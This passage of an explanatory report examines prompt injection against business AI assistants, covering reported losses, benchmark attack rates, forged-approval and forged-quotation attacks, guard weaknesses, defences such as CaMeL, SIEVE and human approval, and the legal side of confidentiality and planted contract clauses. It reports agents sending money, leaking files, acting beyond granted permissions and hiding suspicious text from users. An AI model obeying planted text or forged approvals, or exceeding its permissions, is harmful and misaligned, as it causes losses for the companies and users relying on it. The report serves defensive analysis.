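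The reported losses occurred in systems other than email. FinBox, a financial technology company, describes a case in which an attacker hid a transfer order in a coding prompt for Grok, xAI's assistant. Grok passed the order to a program that could move money, and the program sent the attacker $204,000 in digital tokens without requiring anyone's approval. An assistant that summarises invoices could cause a loss this way only if it also had permission to pay them.

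OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records two campaigns, both documented by the security company Zscaler, in which instructions on malicious websites led agents to make payments. The record mentions financial losses, but an AI system wrote its text, so it is weak evidence that anyone lost money. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful in May. Darktrace sells email security, and its count covers prompt injection in general.

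The lack of confirmed losses from email is only moderately reassuring, because such losses would be hard to recognise. If the furniture maker's controller paid a false invoice after reading a misleading summary, the company would probably report an ordinary invoice fraud. To trace the payment to the summary, an investigator would need the summary as the controller saw it and the email's underlying code. The company may have kept neither, and the controller may not remember whether they relied on the email or the summary.

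## How well models resist, and what safeguards add

The best AI models of late 2026 resist most planted instructions, but in published tests some attacks still work on nearly all of them. Several recent models have proved much easier to mislead with a false claim, such as a forged approval, than with a direct command. Controls outside the model can limit what a misled agent does, but most don't prevent or catch a false summary.

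### Attack success rates in office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, tests 22 models as agents on long office tasks. PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with a detector in Zhang and colleagues' résumé test. The company took tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work modelled on real professions, and added attacks based on methods its researchers had discovered. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data, planting ransomware and tampering with systems.

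The results are attack success rates, meaning the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
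| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor labels these results "k=5", which could mean that it ran each test case five times, or that it gave the attacker five tries and counted any success. The first reading is more likely because every published rate matches a whole number of successes out of 210, the total for 42 cases run five times each. On that reading, Gemini 4 Carbon failed in 5 of 210 runs. The margins of error probably understate the uncertainty, because they are close to those for 210 unrelated runs, and five runs of one case provide less information than runs of five different cases.

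Newer models often did better. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 33.3% to 7.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 91.4% to 33.3% in two versions. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper or newer model could therefore make it much easier to attack without noticing any change in the agent's ordinary work.

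PromptArmor has a commercial interest in these results. It advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to select attacks that work. The benchmark is good evidence that a skilled attacker can fool these models, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed.

### The laboratories' own results

AI developers report much lower attack success rates in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time, about a thirty-sixth of Astra's rate in FrontierBreach. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an AI system that OpenAI built to find weaknesses. OpenAI had also trained Astra against attacks of this kind, and a model is likely to do better on attacks that resemble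 its training.

OpenAI also used a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test contained 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time.

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 from both kinds of test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser in Anthropic's software. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

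| Model | FrontierBreach | Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | Developer's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 27.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0% of 129 browser scenarios |

Opus 5 looks safer than Astra in Gray Swan's test but slightly less safe in FrontierBreach, where the difference is well within the margin of error. The two laboratories may also have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks. Neither ranking is therefore a good basis for choosing between the two models. Both tests show that Astra is much harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

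Even zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe a developer's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in a real company.

In a comparison from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had reported injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Outside tests such as FrontierBreach may therefore be the best evidence customers can get about Google's models.

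### What happens when the attacker tries again

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 2.4%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 91% (1 − 0.976^100). If the 2.4% is instead the chance of at least one success in five attempts, the rate per attempt is about 0.5%, and the chance over 100 attempts is about 38%.

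Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. In a Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, a strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, compared with about 38% and 99% if the attempts had been independent. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through the screen. The success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Independent attempts would have made success practically certain by then. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

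This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose 24% of attempts succeed on one task in ten, and none succeed on the other nine. The average is still 2.4% per attempt, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeated attempts don't help on nine tasks in ten.

Attackers can also reuse what they learn from earlier attempts. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, at a roughly constant rate throughout, and one template worked on nine of the models. An attacker who can buy the same assistant as the target can test attacks in private and send only the version that works, so the company may see a single email after hundreds of failures elsewhere.

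An outside attacker who can't test emails beforehand is at a disadvantage. They usually get no response explaining why an email failed, and a clumsy attempt may lead the company to block the sender.

If a fraudster sends an email to 1,000 companies with a suitable agent, and it has a 2.4% chance of working at each, the expected number of successes is 24, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all 1,000 companies use the same product, one weakness or update affects them all, so the actual number could easily be zero or several hundred.

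### False approvals instead of commands

Most of these tests plant instructions in the material the model reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that such tests cover a shrinking part of the problem. They give the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is ordinary, but the agent should act on it only if the approval is real, which it can't determine from the email alone.

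Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what conditions the sender may pass it on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same questions to an agent's actions. An attacker supplies a false answer to one of them, such as who made the request or who authorised it, that would make the action proper if it were true.

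One study tested two of Meta's injection guards on 4,200 pairs of office emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed authority, for instance by stating that company policy had already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. The other merely said that an automated reply would be fine. The guards performed close to chance at telling the versions apart, with AUC scores of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Neither version contained the stock phrases that such guards check for.

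The agents also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3 should have sent no replies, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. On a separate set of 4,300 cruder attacks written by people, neither model sent anything, but the version with the extra training warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original. The training may have taught the model to ignore suspicious text without telling the user.

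Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise attack emails against an assistant built on the same model. The user had again not authorised any reply. The unrevised emails worked in 0.67% of cases. After up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three parallel attempts, the attacker got the assistant to send a reply in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread, much as Forcepoint's team did with its forged email history. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the original email as an injection but described the forged quotation as something the user had "explicitly stated".

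The best emails also worked on other companies' models without further changes. The success rate was 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

The attacker in this test had large advantages. It knew the agent's system prompt and learned from each failure, and it only had to get the agent to send a reply, which is often harmless. The system prompt also allowed the agent to act on requests that matched company policy, which made the attacker's false claims more useful. However, a fraudster with a copy of the product could have many of the same advantages. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may be harder to deceive.

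A short proof supports the "always" in the title. It compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the finance director has approved a payment, and in the other, a fraudster has forged the approval. Because the agent sees the same evidence in both, it must make the payment with the same probability *q*. It therefore completes the fraud with probability *q* and wrongly blocks the genuine payment with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add up to 1, so any change that reduces one increases the other by the same amount.

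The proof applies only if the agent can't tell the situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it does not establish how often this happens. If the agent can find the finance director's original message in the sent mail, or ask the director, the situations no longer look identical. The practical lesson, which is narrower than the title, is that a better model can't make up for missing evidence, so an agent needs a way to check the most important claims.

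A test by the AI security company Alice comes closer to contract work. A counterparty's cover memo falsely claimed that the other side had waived legal privilege, which keeps a client's legal advice confidential. Eight models were tested as an internal assistant summarising the memo for a deal, and seven included privileged analysis in their output. The test covered only one scenario and came from a company that sells protection, but in that scenario a false legal claim was enough to get privileged material into the summary.

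Developers agree more about prompt injection than their headline figures suggest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, but the site's article on Opus 5 suggests that Anthropic may have solved it for browsers. Both could be right if models learn to ignore commands on web pages but still accept a convincing fake approval.

### Separating the reader from the tools

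A company that buys an assistant usually can't retrain the model, but it can put controls around it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points companies that deploy agents towards established controls that follow fixed rules, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the system. These controls don't interpret language, so the text of an email can't change how they work. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre follows the same reasoning in advising companies to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

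One approach is to keep outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, uses two models. Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to find the packaging supplier's renewal email and send the new price to the financial controller. The first model sees only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the email, extracts the price and sends it to the controller. Conventional software runs the program, and the second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the price.

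An instruction in the email to forward the company's price list does not affect the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The supplier can still make the second model return a false price, so CaMeL also records the source of each value and checks it against security rules before any tool runs.

He et al. tested CaMeL alongside their own defence, AttriGuard. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed about 20% less of its ordinary work and used about five times as many tokens, which makes it roughly five times as expensive to run. It completed less because an agent that plans before reading can't easily respond to what it finds. If the manager asks it to deal with whatever the supplier wants, the planning model can't plan much because it doesn't yet know what the supplier wants.

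AttriGuard lets the agent read the outside text, then reruns each step with less influence from that text and blocks any action the agent no longer proposes. In the same tests, it stopped all the standard attacks, reduced the ordinary work completed by about 3% and doubled token use.

AttriGuard offers no guarantee, though. When the attacker knew the defence and could revise the attack repeatedly, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model. Other defences that had done well against standard attacks let through 29.5% to 82.0%. He and colleagues were testing their own defence, so an independent test would be more convincing, but they gave the attacker an unusually strong position.

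*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes simpler arrangements. In one, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. In another, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns an answer in a fixed format, so text in one document can't affect how the model reads the next. Both limit what the assistant can do, so they suit narrow tasks better than a general-purpose assistant.

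### Tracking where data came from

Another kind of safeguard checks the source of each detail in an action, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. *SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has to pay a bill containing both the correct account number and a planted request for an extra "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and draw on the same document, so limiting the agent's tools would not block the planted payment without also blocking the real one.

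SIEVE first turns the user's request into a map of the expected steps. For each detail, the map specifies whether the value should come from the request, from a named field in an earlier result or from somewhere in a longer text. If the user asked to pay $50, the amount must be 50. If the account number should come from the "payee" field, the software rejects a number from anywhere else. A conventional program performs these checks and lets matching actions through immediately.

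Every other action goes to a second stage, which scores it from 0 to 1. A language model's judgement of whether the action is necessary for the task makes up 70% of the score. Relevance to the request, the reliability of the source and the risk of the action each make up 10%. SIEVE blocks actions that score 0.5 or below, approves those that score 0.8 or above and asks the user about the rest.

Liang and colleagues report that 0.34% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a common test for agents, and the agent still completed 87.63% of its ordinary tasks. On AgentLure, whose attacks look like legitimate evidence, 5.94% succeeded. A simulated user answered the confirmation requests, so the results don't show how a busy employee would respond.

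Risk counts for only 10% of the score, so even the most dangerous action can score 0.9 and go through without confirmation. The model that supplies most of the score also reads the earlier results, which may include the attacker's text. A company that uses this for payments could require confirmation for every one, whatever the score.

Tracking sources also doesn't show whether a source is honest. If the controller asks the agent to pay the packaging supplier's invoice, the agent should take the account number from the invoice. If a fraudster wrote the invoice, the false number still comes from the expected source, so tracking doesn't catch it.

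### Limits on permissions and outgoing links

Limiting an assistant's permissions takes less work than redesigning the agent. An assistant that can't send email can't forward a price list, whichever model it uses. The benefit is hard to express as a success rate because the limit blocks some attacks completely and doesn't affect others. The limit also prevents the assistant from doing legitimate work that requires the removed permissions.

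The files an assistant can read matter as well as the tools it can use. VentureBeat reports that days after Anthropic launched its agent Claude Cowork, PromptArmor's researchers found a way to steal a user's confidential files through it. The user had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential files, and the attacker got a file with hidden instructions into it. No one had to approve the theft. The same attack would have exposed much less if the user had connected a folder with only the files needed for the task.

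Software has to enforce an agent's limits because models interpret written ones loosely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents permission to handle one kind of request from a colleague, then had the colleague, with no attacker involved, ask for something outside that permission. Three leading models each complied between 30% and 36% of the time. After the agents had handled up to ten proper requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied only 7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro still complied about 24% of the time.

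Blocking links and images that lead outside the company would close the route that EchoLeak and SearchLeak used. There is no good measurement of how much this helps in general, and Microsoft's experience suggests that the result depends on how the blocking is done, since both attacks passed through sites on its approved list. The safest version also turns outside links into plain text that the user must copy, which is less convenient. Links to the company's own files can keep working, so a lawyer can still jump from a summary to the clause.

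### Human approval

The most familiar safeguard is to ask a person before each important action. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions. The table shows how often tasks ended in an unwanted outcome.

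| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model far more than the newer one, which already made fewer mistakes. The policy barely changed Astra's rate of data leaks. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict ordinary use. The tasks also measured mistakes in general, not only those caused by prompt injection.

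A clear rule from the user can have a similar effect. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked for a permitted internal task and for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

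Both tests relied on the model to request the user's approval. A planted message can make it look as if the user has already agreed, as the forged quotations did. An approval step in the software doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because it holds every outgoing message until someone presses a button.

The protection that human approval offers depends on the person's attention. Suppose a financial controller approves 40 actions a day, or about 10,000 in a working year, and one of them is fraudulent. After months of harmless requests, the controller will probably have stopped reading them closely. Heimann and colleagues worry about the same effect when guards raise too many false alarms over contracts. SIEVE is designed to ask for approval less often, which helps only if the software picks the right cases to ask about.

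If the approval screen shows the assistant's own summary, a false summary can lead the controller to approve the request. The controller should instead see the recipient's full address, the attachments and the sender of the original email, taken directly from the mail system. Some fraud will still succeed, because a forged thread that misleads the model may also mislead the controller. A company therefore can't estimate the combined risk by multiplying the two error rates as if they were unrelated.

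### A contract tool that only reports

The two settings need different safeguards. The furniture maker's review software only answers questions about a contract, while an inbox agent can forward mail.

| Safeguard | Contract tool that only reports | Inbox agent that can forward mail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planning model | Little help, since the tool takes no actions | Stops emails from adding steps to the plan |
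| AttriGuard | None, since it checks only tool calls | Blocks many forwards that an email caused |
| Source tracking | Shows which clause an answer came from, but not for "none" | Catches a recipient's address taken from the email |
| Fewer permissions | Prevents leaks from other files | Prevents leaks and some unwanted actions |
| No outside links or images | Closes a way out for data | The same, but the agent can still send mail |
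| Human approval | The lawyer's review, if the lawyer reads the contract | Useful if rare and based on the original email |

The first step in securing the contract tool is to give it only the contract and the playbook, with no access to mail or the web. It then has few secrets to reveal beyond the playbook and nowhere to send them. This restriction is inexpensive and makes the model's resistance to data theft much less important. The remaining danger is a wrong answer, such as "none" for service levels when the contract does specify them.

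Extraction that reproduces the visible page, such as Li's Prism, removes one source of wrong answers, and a language model used as a guard can catch many planted clauses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' pattern of separate readers could add further protection. A fresh copy of the model would read each passage alone and answer only whether it contains a measurable service commitment, and conventional software would report "yes" if any copy did. A clause in section 12 claiming that lawyers had settled the matter could not then affect how the model reads the schedule on page 34. The supplier would have to put the claim next to the promise it was meant to hide, where a lawyer is more likely to see both.

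This arrangement would raise more false alarms. If the model produced a false yes on 1% of passages, and its errors were independent, a contract of 13 passages would have about a 12% chance of at least one false yes. A lawyer can check each one quickly because it is tied to a single passage. A bigger drawback is that a copy reading one passage may miss a definition elsewhere that changes the passage's meaning. It would be worth testing the method on Heimann and colleagues' published attacks before relying on it.

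### An inbox agent that can forward mail

The $88,000 invoices that Sublime found contained hidden instructions for the inbox agent to forward the invoice to what looked like the accounts department. If the controller had asked the agent only to sort newsletters, nothing would have prompted a planning model that never read the invoice email to forward anything.

The case is harder if the controller has told the agent to forward invoices as they arrive, because forwarding is then part of its job. Software can require that the recipient's address come from the controller's settings and never from an email, which blocks the hidden instruction. But the agent would still send the false invoice to the real accounts department, because the controller told it to forward invoices.

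An email the agent forwards therefore shouldn't look as if the controller has approved it. The mail system can keep the original sender's address visible and add a notice that software forwarded the message without human review. The accounts department can confirm new bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file, which works whether the fraudster deceived the agent, the controller or both.

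## Confidentiality and legal responsibility

A company can lose control of confidential text even if no one attacks its assistant. The text may go to outside suppliers, appear in answers to employees who shouldn't see it, or end up in an unapproved chatbot. If a supplier plants a clause that misleads a reviewing model, the customer will probably bear the loss unless it can prove deception, though no court seems to have decided such a case.

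### Copies held by vendors

When the furniture maker's purchasing manager loads a contract into review software, the text usually leaves the company's systems. The software vendor stores the file and sends its text to a model, which another company often runs. Both the vendor and the company running the model may keep a record of the request so they can investigate faults or misuse, and the vendor may also keep a search index and backups. Deleting the original file doesn't necessarily delete these copies.

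CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that, according to Microsoft, the company does not train models on customers' interactions with Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the OpenAI service it uses does not cache their content or review it for abuse. But Microsoft stores prompts and responses in encrypted form, with citations to the information behind each response, and the customer's administrators can search these records.

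The records could help an investigator find out whether a false summary led to a payment. They are also another store of confidential text for the company to protect, and opponents in a lawsuit may demand access to them. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect its Enterprise customers, so an employee using a personal account had less protection than one using a company's Enterprise account.

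A user's chats can also become evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes a February 2026 ruling in which a New York federal judge refused to shield a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence to securities fraud charges. The chatbot was not a lawyer, and the defendant had not used it at his lawyer's direction. A manager who asks a chatbot about the company's weak points in a contract dispute with a supplier may be creating a document that the supplier's lawyers can obtain.

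Some vendors also have standing access to their customers' systems. Bush and Gray describe an August 2025 breach in which an attacker stole access tokens for Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, and used them to reach customer data at more than 700 organisations. The attacker did not have to manipulate the model or deceive the organisations' employees.

Some organisations avoid outside processing altogether. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the European Parliament banned AI tools on work devices because many of them sent data to the cloud.

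### Files shared too widely

Copilot can open only what its user can open, but many users can open more than their employer realises. Suppose someone at the furniture maker mistakenly shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company, and nobody noticed for years because they didn't know where to look. An employee who asks Copilot about pay may now get an answer from that folder.

In February 2025, the Israeli security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could still return material from more than 20,000 repositories on GitHub, a site for storing program code, after their owners had deleted them or made them private. The repositories belonged to more than 16,000 organisations. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved copies while they were public. The case shows how an assistant can make an old sharing mistake easy to find, but the figures don't measure oversharing inside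 companies, for which no comparable count seems to exist.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends two controls. One hides selected SharePoint sites from Copilot, and the other stops Copilot from processing items with a chosen confidentiality label. Neither corrects file permissions, so an employee who was mistakenly given access to a salary folder can still open it without Copilot.

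### The Copilot confidential-email fault

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even where a company had set a policy to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Microsoft did not explain further at the time, so it is unclear whether a software update caused the fault or the policy had never worked for those folders.

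The dates are also uncertain. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* has the most detailed timeline. Microsoft issued its first alert on 3 February and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January, which could be when the fault began or when customers first reported it. Office 365 for IT Pros treats it as the date of the first reports, so the fault may have started earlier. On 19 February the fix had not reached every affected system, and Microsoft expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. The fault therefore lasted at least four weeks for some customers.

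Inbox messages seem to have been unaffected. But a sent reply often quotes the message it answers, so TechRadar presumes Copilot could also read incoming mail in those threads. Microsoft did not publish the number of customers or messages involved. GMX reports that a support site for England's National Health Service suggested it had been affected, although the service said patient information had not been exposed.

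Microsoft told ITPro that the fault had given nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible, since Copilot was summarising users' own drafts and sent mail. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept, because the policy was meant to keep Copilot away from this mail and did not. Microsoft said it had fixed the fault with a configuration update for business customers worldwide.

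Even when the policy works, Copilot can still reveal that a protected message exists. Microsoft says blocked items still appear among the citations in Copilot's answer, although Copilot does not read their content. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired policy with a confidential email about an invented project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its contents.

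### Unapproved tools

None of these controls covers a tool the company doesn't know about. Bush and Gray cite a 2025 industry report's finding that security and IT teams did not manage 91% of the AI tools in use at companies. ITPro cites a finding by Netskope, a security company, that almost a third of workers use AI covertly. These figures are compatible because a company might have dozens of unmanaged tools that only a few employees use.

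In March 2025 a former contractor to the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT without authorisation. It contained personal details of people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. When the agency disclosed the upload in October, it estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected and said it had no evidence that the information had become public.

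Employees often do this to finish work faster, according to *AI Prompt Injections*, advice for employers from the law firm Mintz. Mintz recommends telling staff which tools they may use, training them in the risks and using software to detect unapproved tools. A ban is unlikely to work if the approved tool is much worse than the one employees use at home.

### What lawyers must do

Lawyers have more specific duties than most other users. In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which interprets the ABA's Model Rules as they apply to generative AI. Most US states have adopted those rules in some form. The committee's opinions influence state regulators but don't bind them.

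The committee requires lawyers to consider who might see the client information they enter into a tool. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent first. A standard sentence in an engagement letter is not enough, because the client has to understand the particular risk. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who has. The committee was also concerned that a shared tool could reveal one client's information to lawyers in the same firm who work for another client.

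Lawyers must also check a tool's output, but how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a lawyer who has many long contracts to summarise. If the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every remaining contract.

This is sensible advice for ordinary errors, which a sample can reveal. But a test on contracts written in good faith doesn't show how the tool will handle a clause planted to mislead the model. A lawyer could follow the committee's example carefully and still miss such a clause.

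Later guidance puts more emphasis on what goes into the tool. In the Connecticut case described below, Judge Walter Spader wrote that lawyers must know and review what they feed into AI systems as well as what comes out. Alston & Bird, a US law firm, extends this advice to documents from business counterparties and suggests pasting a PDF's text into a plain text editor to reveal hidden wording. Bush and Gray argue that, under the Model Rules, a lawyer who relies on AI review without safeguards against prompt injection may be breaching the duties of competence and supervision, though they cite no disciplinary case.

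Brazilian guidance on checking AI output appears stricter than the ABA's. Sagin reports in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that an ethics tribunal of the São Paulo bar requires partners to ensure full review of what junior lawyers produce with AI.

### What other businesses must do

The purchasing manager is not a lawyer, so these professional rules don't apply. The furniture maker's duties come mainly from the confidentiality clauses it has signed and from data protection law.

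A confidentiality clause typically lets the recipient use information for a stated purpose and share it with employees and advisers who need it. Many older clauses don't mention AI vendors. If a vendor processes the text only on the company's instructions and has its own duty of confidentiality, the company can argue that using the vendor is permitted. The argument is much weaker for a free chatbot whose provider may train on the text. Some newer clauses prohibit AI processing outright. A clause that requires the company to destroy all copies when the deal ends can also be hard to comply with if the vendor still has logs.

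The Copilot fault could have put a careful company in breach of contract. Suppose a supplier had banned AI processing of its terms, and the furniture maker had relied on a confidentiality label to comply. Copilot might still have summarised the manager's sent replies, which quoted the supplier's terms. The supplier would have a claim for breach but would struggle to show any loss if only the manager saw the summary.

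Careless use can also weaken a company's rights in its own information. As Bush and Gray explain, US federal law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that lets employees paste price lists into any chatbot will find it harder to show that it took such measures.

The EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protect personal data, which in a supplier's contract means names, signatures and contact details, not prices. Mailboxes contain far more personal data. A company that uses an AI vendor to process personal data needs a written contract with that vendor, and the vendor needs the company's authorisation to pass the data to a model supplier. An employee who uses an unapproved tool bypasses both requirements.

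A data breach under the GDPR includes accidental and unauthorised disclosure, so it doesn't require an attacker. The company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of one, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The deadline is hard to meet if the company has no record of what an employee uploaded.

### Who bears the loss from a planted clause

Suppose the packaging supplier's renewal contains text that makes the manager's AI assistant report that the terms are unchanged, and the manager signs without reading the attachment. The furniture maker would then pay 9% more and have to give six months' notice to end the contract.

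In English and American law, a signature normally binds a company to the whole contract, whether or not anyone there read it. Lawyers often call this the duty to read. A wrong AI summary probably doesn't change this, because the company chose to rely on the assistant, much as it might have relied on a junior employee, and the new price was in the contract. Unless an exception applies, the furniture maker bears the loss.

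Misrepresentation is the most promising exception. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, lets a party cancel a contract if it agreed because of the other side's fraudulent or material misrepresentation and was justified in relying on it. English law has a similar rule and also allows damages in many cases.

Under the Restatement, an act meant to stop someone from learning a fact is equivalent to a statement that the fact does not exist. An instruction written to keep a price rise out of a model's summary arguably fits that description, even though it asserts nothing about the price.

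Reliance is harder to prove because the manager relied on the assistant's summary and never saw the planted text. The furniture maker could argue that the supplier intended the assistant to pass on a false message, just as if the supplier had lied to an employee who then told the manager. The supplier would reply that anyone who opened the attachment could see the real price. Under the Restatement, the deceived party's carelessness alone does not usually defeat the claim, but some American courts reject it if that party could have learned the truth by reading the contract.

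The furniture maker would also have to show that the planted text caused the mistake. Models also miss clauses in contracts without planted text, so the supplier could argue that the assistant might have missed the change anyway. The furniture maker could test this by running the assistant on the file with and without the planted text, but only if it had kept the original file and could still use the same model.

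| What the supplier planted | The customer's best argument | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to report no changes | The supplier concealed the instruction, which suggests intent to deceive | The real terms were still visible |
| A visible claim that the terms are unchanged | This is an ordinary false statement of fact | The same document contradicts it |
| A visible instruction to AI reviewers | Its purpose was to keep the customer from learning a term | The customer could have read the instruction and objected |
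| An old drafting note left in by accident | A false statement can be material even if nobody meant to deceive | A careful reader might have recognised it as a leftover |

A duty of good faith helps the customer more in some countries than in others. American contract law requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, but generally not in negotiating it. English courts recognise no general duty to negotiate in good faith. French, German and Brazilian law extend some form of the duty to the period before signature, so a customer there could complain about the supplier's conduct in drafting the contract as well as about a false statement.

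If a law firm reviewed the renewal and relied on an AI summary, the furniture maker could sue the firm for negligence to recover its loss. A claim against the software vendor would usually be harder, because vendors limit their liability by contract and warn customers to check the output, as Microsoft does for Copilot.

Bush and Gray list fraud, unfair competition, trade secret and computer access laws as possible grounds for one business to sue another over prompt injection, but they cite no decision about a contract. In the closest decisions, courts punished people who hid instructions in court documents.

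### The Connecticut decision

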